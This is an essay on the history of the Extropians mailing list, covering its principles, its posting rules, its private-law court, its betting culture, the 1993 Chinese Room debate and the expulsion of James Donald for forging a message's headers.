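# Debate norms, moderation and flame wars on the Extropians mailing list

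## What the Extropians list was and who ran it

The Extropians list was an email discussion list, started in 1991, where libertarian technology enthusiasts argued about life extension, artificial intelligence, nanotechnology (machinery on the scale of molecules), space settlement and politics. For almost its entire existence it belonged to the Extropy Institute (ExI), a small Californian non-profit led by the philosopher Max More. The list's subscribers distrusted authority on principle, but they quarrelled often, and someone had to decide how to handle their disputes.

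According to Reason's *How 1990s Libertarians Laid the Groundwork for Cryptocurrency*, the movement began before the list, at the University of Southern California, where More, an Oxford graduate then called Max O'Connor, won a doctoral place in 1987. He changed his name in California to mark the fresh start. In the autumn of 1988, he and a fellow student, Tom Bell, published 50 copies of a journal, *Extropy*. Bell coined the word "extropy" as the opposite of entropy, the tendency of things to run down.

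### What Extropians believed

The movement's nearest thing to a creed was *The Extropian Principles*, which More kept revising. He posted version 2.6 to the list on 25 July 1996 because many newer subscribers might never have read it. It has five headings. Boundless Expansion is the pursuit of more intelligence, an unlimited lifespan and the removal of political, cultural and biological limits. Self-Transformation means working on one's own body and mind, by reason and experiment and at one's own risk. Dynamic Optimism is the expectation that effort will bring a better future, in contrast to both religious faith and gloom. Intelligent Technology is the use of science to overcome "natural" limits, up to an eventual merger of people with their machines. Spontaneous Order is the economist Friedrich Hayek's term for order that arises from many people's separate choices without a plan. More's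 examples were biological evolution and the free market.

More claimed only that Extropians shared these attitudes "to various degrees", but their politics were fairly uniform. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, wrote in *The Extropian Creed* that the vast majority were radical libertarians who wanted to abolish all or nearly all government. The official wording was milder. The welcome message that David McFadzean posted as the list's manager in October 1996 stated that many subscribers called themselves libertarians.

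Two of these commitments concern how a discussion should run, and they later conflicted. The first is to open argument. More wrote that Extropians prefer independent evaluation to conformity and that central command "constrains exploration, diversity, and dissenting opinion". The second is to private ownership and voluntary agreement, which the 1996 text addresses less directly. It never uses the word "property", but More did write that the free market embodies spontaneous order and that goodwill is due to those "who respect our rights". Among the first books he recommended was David Friedman's *The Machinery of Freedom*, which argues for a society where private firms supply even law and policing. Readers of that book would already be familiar with the idea that a forum's owner decides who may use it.

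Two years later More put both commitments into the "Open Society" section of *The Extropian Principles, v. 3.0* (1998). He wrote, "More dangerous than bad ideas is the coercive suppression of bad ideas." He also allowed that people may submit to stricter arrangements in clubs, private communities or companies, "so long as individuals are free to leave". His objection is to coercion, so on this view a government that silences a speaker commits a wrong but a club that ejects a noisy member does not, since the member can talk elsewhere.

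A club can be within its rights to throw out people who disagree and still become duller by doing so. In 1996 More contrasted voluntary institutions with "rigidly hierarchical, authoritarian groupings" that suppress dissent, and he did not limit the remark to states. Both the list's owners and a subscriber in trouble with them could therefore quote More in their own defense.

In the Principles, More also favoured "careful and cautious development of powerful technologies", but he rejected what he called irresponsible doomsday predictions and told Extropians to dismiss gloom and defeatism. This did not stop all subscribers from discussing dangers. In July 1993 the economist Robin Hanson asked the list to name the biggest problems that the coming technologies would bring. His own suggestions included runaway nanotechnology, "insolent AI" and genocide by bioweapon.

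### How an email list works

An email list is a single address with a program that sends a copy of each incoming message to every subscriber. It has no front page or ranking, and no editor unless the owners choose to approve messages one by one. Any subscriber can reply, and on the Extropians list replies went to everyone by default. McFadzean explained to newcomers that the software changed each message's header to make this happen, so a subscriber who wanted to write to one person had to enter that person's address by hand.

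Messages sent by mistake also went to everyone on the list. Extropy Institute's *Extropians Digest V93 #0394* (1993), which collects messages from mid-July of that year, contains an example. A subscriber, Dean Tribble, had sent the list's software a string of requests for help, which went to all the readers. Steve Witham wrote to let him know, and his note went to all the readers too.

Nothing in this arrangement limits how much one person posts. The author spends a few minutes writing a message, and every subscriber then spends at least a few seconds on it, even if only to see who sent it and delete it. If 300 subscribers each spend half a minute reading a message, it takes up two and a half hours of their time in total, which the author doesn't notice.

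The list was busy. The July 1993 digest holds 23 messages and runs to about 70,000 bytes. It was the 394th of the year, so if the numbering began in January, about two digests went out each day. At that size, they would have carried about 45 messages a day. Traffic was similar seven years later, when the archive's index for August 2000 lists 1,633 messages, or about 53 a day.

A reader who finds the volume of messages too high can delete messages unread, leave, or complain. A complaint also goes to everyone on the list, and the replies to it add to the volume. Insults increase it even faster, because a person insulted in front of the whole list usually wants to reply there too. This is how a flame war, a self-perpetuating chain of insulting messages, starts. Disagreement about what counts as noise makes the problem worse, since some subscribers joined for the same threads that others consider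 clutter.

Timothy May, who had been one of the list's most active contributors before he left, did not think volume was the main thing to worry about. In January 1996 he looked back on the list for the Cypherpunks, a similar list about cryptography and privacy. In *Noise and the Nature of Mailing Lists* (1996), he compared a good list to a crowded bar, lively and prone to bursts of noise, and a quiet one to an empty bar with a few drunks staring into their beers. He argued that readers can thin out a busy list with filters, while reviving a dead one is much harder. This is a good point, though May had an interest in the matter because he had helped make the list busy.

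### From private list to public archive

Perry Metzger, a computer security specialist, started the list and "very soon turned it over", as More recalled in August 1996. He almost certainly started it in 1991, because Hal Finney, a cryptographic programmer and later a pioneer of Bitcoin, remembered joining in August of that year. Metzger kept posting heavily until he "went cold turkey", as More put it in May 2001. The Institute's founding date is less clear. More's mission statement of November 1997 gives 1992, which would make the list older than the Institute that owned it. Natasha Vita-More's *ANNOUNCE: Extropy Institute's Future* (2006) and Reason both give 1990. Perhaps 1992 was the year of legal incorporation.

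Greg Burch, a lawyer and ExI director, gave the fullest short history of the list's early governance in *META: List Principles, Guidelines and Procedures* (1998). Subscribers put "META" in the subject line of messages about the list itself. Burch recalled that the list began with a charter and rules on etiquette and discipline, and that most of the early participants knew one another outside the list. For "a significant period" only ExI members and other paying subscribers could take part. Readers were also not to forward a message without its author's permission, a rule the Institute repeated at the head of the July 1993 digest.

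Within a year of that digest, the conversation had nearly stopped. In June 1994 James Wilson, who read both lists, forwarded the Extropians' official statistics to the Cypherpunks. They showed 24 messages from 21 people in about a week, with nobody posting more than twice. May and Metzger had both left by then. In January 1996 May reported that traffic had fallen below one message a day, but he had heard this from others and invited current subscribers to correct him. The 1994 figures are much more reliable, and they show that the list shrank but not why.

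Around the middle of 1995 ExI moved the list to Majordomo, a standard list-management program, changed its host and stopped charging. People who had never met the founders, or each other, began to join. In July 1996 the list moved again, to a server that McFadzean managed, and a public archive opened. "The list has always been private, but now it's not," More wrote that August. More's date and Burch's differ by a year, probably because they refer to different changes. Entry became free in 1995, and posts stopped being confidential in 1996.

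More's 1997 statement slightly complicates this, because in it he still called the list "members-only" and counted a subscription among the benefits of a $95 membership. But he also told any reader how to join by sending a one-line email, so the phrase was probably left over from earlier or a bit of salesmanship. In May 1998 More announced a plan to split the list in two. One list would be open to everybody, including "anti-Extropian" subscribers, and the other would be for ExI members who did not want to keep debating the basics. Burch's new rules followed in August.

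The extropy-chat list replaced the Extropians list in 2003. ExI closed in May 2006, when Vita-More, then its president, announced that the board considered its mission essentially complete. The extropy-chat list continued after the closure under the name ExI-Chat.

### Who held authority

The list's administrator controlled it day to day. Harry Shapiro, also called Hawk, held that role in 1993 and signed the digests as List Administrator. Ray Cromwell, a programmer, helped to run the early list. McFadzean took over as administrator with the July 1996 move, and by 1998 he held the title of Electronic Communications Officer. More, as ExI's president, and the directors ranked above the administrators. One director, Burch, gave the list its new written rules in 1998. E. Shaun Russell acted for the Institute in list matters around the turn of the century.

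Burch wrote that ExI was the list's "owner" (the quotation marks are his), that expulsion was its "sole prerogative", and that it could unsubscribe anybody at any time without notice. But in 1993 the list ran on hardware lent by the Free Software Foundation, a separate organisation. ExI's property consisted of the list's name, the roll of subscribers and the right to decide who stayed on it.

In October 2001 a subscriber, Russell Whitaker, set up an outside list for "hardcore libertarians" and called it exi-liberty. More replied that he was welcome to run the list, but not under that name, because ExI did not sponsor it. He suggested "extropic-libertarians" instead. His reply applied the 1998 doctrine on a small scale, since he protected what belonged to ExI but did not object to people talking elsewhere.

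Several subscribers later became prominent in debates about AI. In *a double feature on the extropians*, Maxwell Tabarrok writes that the movement's members included Eliezer Yudkowsky, who became one of the best-known writers on the danger of AI that humans can't control; Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*; Hanson; the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler; and Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research.

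### What survives of the messages

The list's public archive begins in July 1996. On 3 August of that year, a couple of weeks after the archive started, More told a subscriber that there was no public archive for the previous five years. A subscriber recalling the early days in *Re: PR disasters* (June 2000) explained that members had agreed to keep no archives because they feared people would censor themselves if they expected their words to be held against them later. More also acknowledged that some members had wanted to speak without their employers finding out.

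The agreement complicated later publication of the messages. Tim Freeman, a subscriber, pointed out in August 1996 that anyone who put the old messages online would need permission "from a ton of people" or else take the blame from them, and he considered everything of value there "essentially lost". Hanson proposed that one volunteer collect everybody's private copies and permissions, and that a program then remove the messages of anyone who had not agreed, along with any quotations from them. More seconded the idea and said he had almost all the postings himself, mostly on floppy disks.

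Three years later Yudkowsky learned that the early years were missing and protested, largely in capital letters, comparing the loss to the burning of the Library of Alexandria. More replied in June 1999, "Eliezer, relax!" He said he still had practically all of the missing material and believed that at least a couple of others did too. These were private copies, though, and Finney was still lamenting the loss in 2006, in a passage that Giulio Prisco, a long-time subscriber, quotes in Turing Church's *The extropian roots of cryptoeconomics*.

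The public can read only scraps of the list from before July 1996. Some digests from the summer of 1993 are online, such as the July issue and another of 1 August. The August copy was sent to More's university address, and the July one also passed through his university's computers, so both may well come from his own mailbox. Other traces are on neighbouring lists, including Wilson's statistics and May's recollections. Much of the remaining evidence about the early years comes from memory, often that of people who had run the list or had left it, and both groups had reasons to remember it in a particular way.

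The record is far better after July 1996. One archive covers the old list from then until 2003, and the official extropy-chat archive begins in October 2003. A searchable version with about 130,000 messages from some 2,000 authors went online in March 2026. Seven years of traffic at the August 2000 rate would come to a similar total, about 140,000.

Dates in the archive can be wrong even in the good years. The index for August 2000 dates its last message to February 2036, apparently because the archiving software took dates from the clock on each sender's computer.

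## Written rules and habits of argument

On 4 October 1996 a subscriber who signed as Hara Ra asked the list's administrator to post the rules, having lost a copy in a computer crash. McFadzean replied with the whole welcome message, which More had also signed as ExI's president. The following April another subscriber, Mike C., sent the numbered rules to the list again, with their wording unchanged, under the heading "Remember The Faqs". The heading suggests that he thought people were ignoring the rules.

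More and McFadzean were slightly apologetic about having rules at all. They told newcomers that they did not like "rules for their own sake" and only wanted to keep the discussion polite and worth the subscribers' time. Staying on the list counted as accepting the rules. This would have mattered to libertarians, because it made the rules a contract that people could leave.

### Volume and insults

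Some of the rules were meant to reduce traffic. Subscribers were supposed to quote "just a couple of lines" of any message they answered. Many mail programs copied the entire original into a reply, so a thread of ten replies could deliver its first message eleven times. The rules also prohibited "me-too" messages, which contained almost no information but took as long to open and delete as messages that made an argument. Both problems were worse because replies went to the whole list by default.

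Subject lines were supposed to carry a prefix. Besides META, these included PHIL for philosophy, SCI for science, CHAT for small talk and POLL. Readers could then delete a whole category unopened. ExI required the prefixes for polls and list business but only encouraged the others.

The rule on insults was "fighting and insulting are not allowed!" People who couldn't resist were to do it by private email. An annoyed subscriber could do nothing, reply off the list, or complain formally to the administrator, who acted as judge under a private legal code with a right of appeal. These options are numbered 1, 2 and 5 in both postings. Options 3 and 4 were probably commands, available in the list's older software, for hiding a person's messages.

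ExI was strictest with people who had been flamed. In its rules, it told anyone who wanted to defend their honour, set the facts straight, or announce to the whole list that they would no longer read the offender "DON'T", in spaced-out capitals. ExI treated such replies as flames too and warned that it might censure or remove the people who sent them. An insult becomes a flame war when the victim responds in public, so it is easiest to stop one at the second message.

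However, this meant that a subscriber falsely called a liar could not deny it in front of the people who had read the accusation. From July 1996, the accusation also stayed in a public archive.

### "Not a forum for debating the basics"

The fourth rule was about content. ExI wanted the list used for exchanging "new information and techniques", and "not as a forum for debating the basics". Subscribers disagreed, often in a lively way, but rarely about "really basic issues". Going by past experience, arguments in favour of socialised medicine or dying a natural death at sixty, for example, were likely to be "refuted, and finally ignored".

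ExI threatened to remove people from the list if they insulted others or retaliated, but it set no penalty for defending the welfare state. A newcomer who did so could expect a few rebuttals and then no further replies.

The welcome message included a longer justification by Finney, who gave two reasons. His practical reason was that nobody could make a convincing case for physical immortality "in a page or two", so people who found the idea absurd should read the books before arguing. Extropians "are not dogmatists", he wrote, and they welcomed objections about practical obstacles because they needed to hear about those obstacles in time to remove them. His other reason concerned people who found Extropian ideas immoral rather than impractical. He thought they probably would not benefit from the discussion, that most people find the ideas either attractive or abhorrent from the start, and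 that messages praising government or death led to "serious flaming".

There is a reasonable case for these practices, since most specialist groups refuse to reargue their foundations every week, and an open list with a steady supply of newcomers would otherwise have done little else. But a biology seminar can take evolution for granted because anybody can check the evidence, whereas the Extropians were also taking for granted a moral and political position that most people outside the list rejected. Finney's distinction between practical and moral objections is also hard to apply. Someone who says that private police forces would prey on the poor is making both a practical prediction and a moral complaint. The recommended reading did not challenge the list's assumptions, since none of its twelve books argues against life extension or free markets.

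The rule left much open to debate, including deep disputes in libertarian theory. In a 1993 exchange that predates this text of the rules, David Friedman and Hanson both took a stateless society as given and argued about whether one of its parts would work. Friedman, whose *The Machinery of Freedom* was on the reading list, argued in the *Extropians Digest* of 1 August that such a society would probably have no copyright or patents, even if people would be better off with them. In his system, legal rules come from bargains between pairs of protection agencies. If one more customer agrees to respect an author's copyright, the two parties bear the full cost of the agreement, but the author writes only slightly more for one extra paying reader, and most of the benefit goes to third parties. So the bargain never gets made. Friedman called this a flaw in anarcho-capitalism, though not a fatal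 one. Hanson replied in the *Extropians Digest* of 9 August that if the argument were sound, publishers should already be selling each reader the right to copy all their future books, and they weren't.

The views treated as basic also shifted over the years. In August 1999 a subscriber called Mark recalled joining when the list had "an explicit anarcho-capitalist bias" and called the recent changes a "wimp-out". Robert Bradbury, a frequent contributor, answered that freedom had to be balanced against the risks of very open societies. By May 2002 one subscriber wanted "anti-extropian suggestions" denounced and rooted out. Harvey Newstrom proposed instead to give them their own label and mailing list.

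In *Grappling with reality*, Bradbury (2000) urged subscribers in April 2000 to read two books by bioethicists who objected to life extension. He seems to have sensed that a group that rarely hears its opponents can easily come to think they have no case. He had already decided that the bioethicists' arguments were weak, and he could not see how any argument could stand if it implied condemning billions of people to death. He recommended the books so that people would be ready to answer them.

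### References and bets

The list had no rules for how subscribers should conduct an argument. They most often replied point by point. The writer quoted the other person's message, with an angle bracket marking each line, and typed an answer under each part. These replies often ran to several pages and clearly broke the rule about quoting only a couple of lines.

Subscribers also demanded evidence from each other. In July 1993 Nick Szabo, later known for his work on digital contracts, wrote that publicly funded schools and libraries were the biggest marketing channel for William Gibson's novels. Stanton McCandlish asked him in the *Extropians Digest* of 27 July, "Any evidence to support that statement?" McCandlish's own evidence was that he had never seen a class use Gibson. Two weeks later Starr, a libertarian editor, answered Metzger's remarks on natural law with a dictionary entry, a long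 quotation from an academic book and his memory of a lecture, but none of these could settle what Metzger had meant by the term.

When both sides stood by a fact and neither produced a source, somebody might propose a bet. A person who has to risk money should either check the claim or drop it. Cromwell recommended the practice to the Cypherpunks in May 1994 because it made people "go look up the citation". May (1994), in *Extropians Justice*, disagreed. He had posted actively for 19 months, until January 1994, and in his experience a challenge started a new quarrel about the terms, the judging and who would hold the money. Other people took sides, and eventually the quarrel "fizzled out". He could recall one fairly good outcome, a bet involving Hanson in which the loser admitted defeat and might even have paid. May had once turned down a request to judge a dispute about quantum computers.

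Cromwell conceded that bets had worked better in theory than in practice, but he still thought they stopped "is so, is not" exchanges. He recalled that Metzger would often end one by betting a huge sum that he was right. The other person usually went quiet. Nobody took the bet, so the thread ended with the claim unresolved.

These two accounts are largely compatible, since May was asking whether bets established who was right, while Cromwell mostly wanted the noise to stop. Metzger's method is an unreliable test of truth, because if one man offers a huge sum and the other declines, onlookers learn who has more money or more nerve, and the wrong statistic may prevail. Cromwell had a better opinion of an "accountability society" run by another subscriber, Derek Zahn, and credited it with one positive result and almost no flames.

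A case from June 2000 supports May. Carl Bonzer challenged a subscriber named Eliezer, presumably Yudkowsky, to bet money on the claim that another member, Brian, was an idiot. Mike Lorrey accepted at once. Bonzer then changed the terms, offering to bet that Brian would score higher than Lorrey on an IQ test. He suggested that each put up $1,000, that Burch hold the money, and that a professional psychologist give the tests. Grigg (2000), a bystander, relayed the proposal with some excitement in *the challenge is given!!*. Lorrey asked which test they would use, said he distrusted psychologists, and added that the question was not worth $1,000 to him. Bonzer called him a coward. The IQ bet was apparently never settled, but Bonzer revealed that he had also bet a six-pack of pale ale that Lorrey would back out, and he seems to have won that bet.

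In September 2001 Newstrom offered to bet up to a million dollars against another member's prediction, apparently that a robot would be president within ten years. J. R. Molloy asked how anyone would prove whether a president was a robot.

### The Chinese Room thread of 1993

For about two weeks in the summer of 1993, list members argued about whether a computer program could ever understand anything. They were debating a thought experiment from the philosopher John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), in which he tested a theory of mind by asking what it would be like if his own mind worked as the theory claimed. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* outlines it, a person who knows only English sits in a room and follows English instructions for manipulating Chinese characters. To people outside, somebody in the room appears to understand Chinese,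 but nobody does. Searle concluded that a computer, which also only manipulates symbols by rules, cannot understand language either, however well it converses.

Almost everyone on the list thought Searle was wrong. Metzger objected that the man in the room is only one part of the system. Nobody concludes that humans lack consciousness because single neurons do, he argued, so the man's ignorance of Chinese proves nothing about the whole. Witham, in the *Extropians Digest* of 27 July, called Searle's argument the best-known case of someone ruling a thing out because he couldn't imagine it, and thought the fallacy deserved a Latin name. Metzger replied that the novelist Ayn Rand had suffered from it acutely.

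Somebody had asked whether simulating the sum of 2 and 2 was any different from really adding them. McCandlish answered that he could make a cartoon of a calculator displaying a 4, and no adding would have taken place. This is true, but a cartoon only records an answer. A program that works out the sum does add, so his example did not address the kind of simulation in dispute.

Starr was the only defender of Searle whom Finney had ever come across. Much of what Starr first wrote survives only in other people's quotations, but his reply of 31 July is intact in the *Extropians Digest* of 1 August. In it he answered four opponents piece by piece. Cromwell had argued that either physical law governs the mind, in which case a computer can simulate it, or the mind is supernatural. Starr offered a third possibility, that the mind is natural but not mechanical. He held that physics studies things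 that take up space, and that a mind has a location but no size.

Craig Presson complained that Starr had run two people's messages together and attributed Presson's words to Metzger. Starr apologised. Dave Krieger made a more serious complaint. He had written that parts of a mind probably don't program themselves. His reason, taken from Minsky, was that parts that did would be too prone to runaway feedback for evolution to preserve them. Starr had quoted the first sentence, cut the reason, and asked, "Why not? Because you can't imagine such a thing?" Krieger called this deliberate dishonesty and left the discussion with a remark about wrestling with pigs.

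Starr admitted that he had made the cut deliberately but denied any dishonesty. He said he had left the reason out because he could not yet say what was wrong with it. He now objected that Krieger had spoken only of likelihood, so minds might still program themselves. That is a poor answer to an argument about what is likely, but his apology was courteous, and he explained that he was apologising in public so that others would not think badly of him. Both messages would have been offences under the 1996 rules, Krieger's for announcing why he would no longer debate Starr and Starr's for setting the record straight, though Starr's probably did more good than silence would have.

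Meanwhile the two sides had come closer together than they seem to have noticed. Witham had written that nobody was proving that computation is enough to produce a mind, only that Searle had failed to disprove it. Starr quoted this but answered only the next sentence, in which Witham called computation "a perfectly good model". On the same day Finney asked Starr whether a woman would be conscious if her neurons could no longer signal to each other, but a tiny, very fast "demon" ran between them and triggered each one exactly when it would have fired anyway. Finney recalled that Searle had answered yes, which seemed inconsistent to him because the demon does the same job as the man in the room. Starr agreed with Searle's answer. He reasoned that we know that brains cause consciousness but not how, so we don't know how anything else could, though this "doesn't mean that it's impossible".

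That is a much weaker claim than Searle's, and Witham could have accepted most of it. The real disagreement that remained between Starr and the others was over whether it matters if a machine really has a mind when nobody can tell from outside, and each side could have defended its position. Starr had written, in the middle of his long message, that the issue was what minds consist of, not how we recognise them. Anton Sherwood wrote the same evening that he judged by behaviour, and that if the Chinese Room answered mail as a person does, he would have to treat it as conscious.

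The thread drifted off topic. Sherwood tested Starr's claim about things that take up space by asking him whether potential energy does. It was a fair counterexample, but by 8 August it had its own subject line, and Cromwell was explaining the momentum of photons. Tribble had evidently had enough, because he tried to send the list's software a command to hide the thread and posted it to everyone by mistake. In his main reply that day, in the *Extropians Digest* of 9 August, Sherwood worked through a week of Starr's remarks, "cynically rearranged for my convenience", on quantum uncertainty, Darwin and the genetics of homosexuality. He asked only in the last line why anyone should care about a difference that nobody can detect.

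### What point-by-point reply does well and badly

The method is good at catching mistakes. Presson and Krieger could both show exactly what Starr had done to their words, because the originals were there to compare. It also catches technical errors. In July 1993 Hanson posted a small mathematical model of why rich people work. In the *Extropians Digest* of 27 July, a reader who signed as Jay Prime Positive quoted the model's definitions and asked how Hanson could compare a quantity measured in hours with one apparently measured in usefulness. A general reply could easily have missed the mismatch.

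But answering every sentence makes them all look equally important, and a side remark about physics can take over a thread about minds. It also favours people with time to spare, because each reply tends to be longer than the one before and whoever stops first appears to have no answer. Presson declined to go through Starr's long response in detail because such arguments are "endless", and Starr himself admitted that it was "entirely too long". McCandlish sent six messages in under four hours on the night of 26 July, most of them point-by-point replies. Five days later he left the list for a while because it was taking up too much time and disk space, and he admitted that he had added to the traffic.

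Some writers avoided the worst of this. When the roboticist Hans Moravec posted a chapter of his next book, Hanson replied in the *Extropians Digest* of 26 July. He quoted a dozen passages, answered most of them in a sentence or two, and then set out his main objection. Moravec imagined a peaceful, socialist Earth whose laws kept robots tame, surrounded by lawless competition in space. If people could enforce such laws on Earth, Hanson asked, why not in space, and if competition would destroy them in space, why would they survive on Earth?

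Moravec also replied point by point, but the objection stood by itself at the end, where he could hardly overlook it. He gave up a good deal, conceding that in the easiest future the robots take over and that Earth's arrangements would only hold them off for a time. He did not answer one of the smaller points. He had worried that nobody would be left to buy services once robots replaced workers, and Hanson had answered that the robots' owners would do the spending. The *Extropians Digest* of 27 July printed Moravec's reply three times by mistake, and none of the copies mentions the owners.

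## The list's private court, 1993 to 1994

By 1993 the Extropians list had a legal code under which one subscriber could bring charges against another. Many subscribers believed that private law could one day replace the state's, so they also watched to see whether the idea worked.

### Law by agreement

In most countries the state makes the laws, runs the courts and forces everyone in its territory to obey. Some libertarians hold that people could instead choose their law from competing private bodies, much as they choose an insurer. List members called this "polycentric law" or "privately produced law" (PPL). Something like it already exists in commercial arbitration, where two firms agree by contract who will judge any dispute between them. *Moving Beyond Government "Solutions"*, a message sent to the list in October 1996, explained that Extropians questioned the assumption that law and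 state power belong together, and wanted to use law to order their own dealings by consent.

Hanson (1996), in *Minimal Private Law*, reduced the idea to a few parts. Each person may name a person or organisation as a law agent. If Ann accuses Ben of cheating her, the case is decided by an arbitrator whom they or their agents agreed on before the quarrel began. Agreeing early helps because nobody yet knows which judge would suit them. Agents can make such agreements one by one, or join coalitions that have standing arrangements with other coalitions.

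The scheme has no police. If Ben loses and ignores the ruling, other people stop dealing with him and with anyone who remains his customer or friend. If they shunned only Ben, somebody could always profit by trading with him. If Ben thinks the arbitrator was crooked, he pursues a new dispute against the arbitrator in the same way. If Ann and Ben never had an arbitrator in common, Hanson wrote, "there is no law between them".

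Hanson dated his proposal April 1996, so it can't have been the model for the list's court. It is still a useful comparison because it shows how much private law depends on shunning. A trader loses business when everybody avoids him. Shunning is harder on an email list, where a flamer whom most people ignore still reaches every subscriber, and a single reply is enough to keep him going. In 1996 ExI made shunning harder still by banning subscribers from telling the list that they would no longer read an offender.

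### How a case worked

In May 1994, Cromwell described the court to outsiders. May's *Extropians Justice* quotes much of his description. The code prohibited "verbal assaults" in heated debates. A subscriber who felt insulted could press charges, and if he produced evidence, the accused usually got a warning. After three warnings, an offender lost the right to post for 24 to 72 hours so that the list could cool down.

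Every subscriber received a copy of each insult, so evidence can't have been hard to find. Deciding what counted as an insult was harder. In July 1993 James Donald, a subscriber who doubted some of Drexler's claims about tiny mechanical bearings, complained that Drexler had misrepresented him and called him "an ignorant bluffer". Metzger replied, in a digest the Extropy Institute sent out that week, that Drexler was completely right and that Donald showed no sign of understanding the field. Metzger's remark was humiliating but also relevant to whether anyone should believe Donald about bearings. A judge would have had to assess Donald's grasp of nanotechnology or punish people for saying things that might be true.

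Formal complaints went to the list's administrative address, which appeared in digests signed by Shapiro, the administrator. He was presumably the judge, as the administrator was under the 1996 rules. May's account mentions appeals, so people probably used the right of appeal.

Shapiro also exercised authority without a trial. In the same week of July 1993 he halted a discussion of rituals and "metaprogramming" (deliberately reshaping one's own habits of mind). Mark McFadden told the others to hold their replies until late the following week. Krieger, who had posted before he saw the announcement, apologised for seeming to undermine "Harry's authority" over what was relevant. He still argued to the list that the topic mattered and should not be shut off, but he offered this as an opinion and did not treat the order as something a court might overturn.

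Cromwell said the list had needed a court because it was averaging 150 to 300 messages a day, most of them from a handful of people. The digests of July 1993 indicate only about 45 a day. He may have been remembering the worst weeks, or the heavy traffic may have come at another time.

The remedy did not fit this problem very well. The rule Cromwell described was against insults, and a person could send thirty polite messages a day without breaking it. Newstrom, a subscriber at the time, later recalled that people could also complain about someone who flooded the list with "useless garbage", which would have fit the problem better.

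Even in cases about insults, the court could have either increased or reduced traffic. If five people sent half of 150 daily messages, or 15 each, suspending one of them for the full 72 hours would remove 45 messages. But a suspension required three warnings, and so three cases. If subscribers wrote more than 15 messages arguing about each case, the court added more traffic than it removed, even if every verdict was correct. At 300 messages a day, the break-even point would be 30 per case. The threat of suspension may also have restrained people who never faced a charge, but nobody can measure that effect.

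### Setting up a rival court

With a single judge and a single code, the list was not polycentric, though in principle it could have had more of each. Newstrom wrote in February 1999 that ExI had planned to run it "as an anarchy, with no one in charge". Under this plan, each person could join a group with its own rules, called a PPL. Someone with a grievance would complain to his own PPL, which would negotiate with the other person's. This is close to Hanson's later scheme, except that here the two sides would begin to negotiate only after the quarrel had started.

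Newstrom, who said he was the first paid member of the list, announced that he was forming a PPL. By his account, nobody knew who he was or what he believed, and ExI would not set it up. He insisted that ExI either do so or stop sending out welcome messages saying that anyone could form one at any time. He admitted that he was "quite a jerk about it", and he eventually dropped the matter, saying he had only wanted to make a point. Most people wanted neither to run a PPL nor to live under somebody else's. ExI finally declared itself the "default" PPL to which everyone belonged, and ruled that nobody could form another without the existing PPL's approval. Newstrom could remember only one other PPL that was ever formed.

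May gave a different account in *Experiments on Mailing Lists* (1997), where he called the private judging of disputes "the most absurd of all" the list's experiments. He had formed his own protection agency, "Tim's Protection League", with himself as its only member. The list's rules about such agencies did not forbid this, so he became his own justice system and no other could bind him. An agency could discipline its clients, for example by forbidding them to post, but May had little to fear because he was both the owner and the only client.

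The two memories conflict, since May said anyone could do what ExI had refused to let Newstrom do. Perhaps May acted before ExI began to require approval, in which case his agency could be the other one Newstrom remembered. Or he may have declared himself independent without asking. Both men were writing years later and both had been making mischief, so neither is a fully reliable source on the exact rules.

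May's one-man agency exposed a real weakness, though Hanson's scheme has an answer to it. Under that scheme, a person who refuses every arbitrator can't be sued, but he can't sue either, and sensible people will hesitate to deal with him. May risked none of this on the list, because his messages reached everyone whatever agency he belonged to, and people evidently kept answering them. His complaint that the judges had little incentive to be "rational" has the same cause. A commercial arbitrator who judges badly loses customers, but nobody on the list was paying for judgments or could easily get one elsewhere.

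ExI's requirement of approval is more defensible than Newstrom made it sound. In a society of private protection firms, a new firm isn't much use to its clients if no established firm will negotiate with it, so newcomers always need some acceptance. But a large society would have many firms, and a newcomer rejected by one could approach another. On the list, ExI was the only established firm, so its approval amounted to a licence from a monopoly, which is what libertarians object to in a state.

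ExI's monopoly also had a technical basis, because only the person who controlled the server could block someone from posting. A rival agency could ask its own members to stop posting, but it could not suspend an outsider, whatever its members had agreed.

Newstrom thought it sad that people who espoused spontaneous order "couldn't actually get it to work on the List". In *No Mods, No Masters*, the legal scholars Sobel and Grimmelmann later argued more generally that it is a mirage to hope digital rules can free online communities from human moderators. They also argued that moderation is mostly not imposed by outsiders. The court fits the second claim well, as no government or company had asked the Extropians for charges, warnings and appeals.

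### The removal of James Donald

The best-documented penalty of the period was the managers' removal of Donald, who had argued with Drexler about bearings. The warning system did not provide for this penalty. According to Cromwell's account, which May quoted, Donald had bypassed the list's security by forging a message's headers so that it appeared to come from Metzger.

The sender's own software fills in the name on an email, and at that time it was easy to put in somebody else's. On most lists a forged message would have been a nasty trick that caused some confusion, but Cromwell explained that it was worse on this one because the software charged each subscriber's account for use. A message sent in Metzger's name would take credits from his account, distort the list's statistics, and perhaps use up his daily message limit.

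This explanation matters because it treats the offence as one against property rather than one of speech. Libertarians disagree about whether a community should punish rudeness, but nearly all of them oppose fraud and theft. Cromwell insisted that the managers had deleted Donald for the forgery "and for no other reason". He added that ExI had given Shapiro full autonomy in managing the list.

His account is not quite consistent, however. He also called the forgery "the final act which led to his removal", which implies earlier ones. Perhaps Donald had already committed lesser offences, and the forgery was the one that nobody could defend. May, who was probably still subscribed then, confirmed that he had seen a forged message and been surprised by it. But he had not followed the details and could not say who had sent it, so the case against Donald rests on the managers' word.

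Donald's complaint came up in November 1994, during an argument on the Cypherpunks list about whether Eric Hughes, one of its founders, could require people to sign their messages cryptographically. May had mentioned the Extropians' old disputes over who owned a list, and Donald replied that those disputes were irrelevant. He wrote that the Extropians list had "claimed to be managed in accord with the principles of justice", while Hughes made "no such grandiose claim". May quoted Donald to disagree with him.

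Donald thought that a list owner who makes no promises may change the rules as he pleases, wisely or foolishly, and that the choice is morally neutral. He was not arguing for a right to stay on other people's lists. In his view, ExI had promised justice, so people could hold it to a standard that did not apply to Hughes. The quoted lines do not mention his own removal, but he obviously had a personal interest in the question.

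The argument is good, and it follows from the Extropians' own principles. If a list offers its members a code, a judge and a right of appeal, the offer is part of what they pay for. It is less clear that ExI broke the bargain in his case, since a just court could also have expelled a forger. In 1998 ExI moved towards Donald's position by claiming the right to expel anybody without notice.

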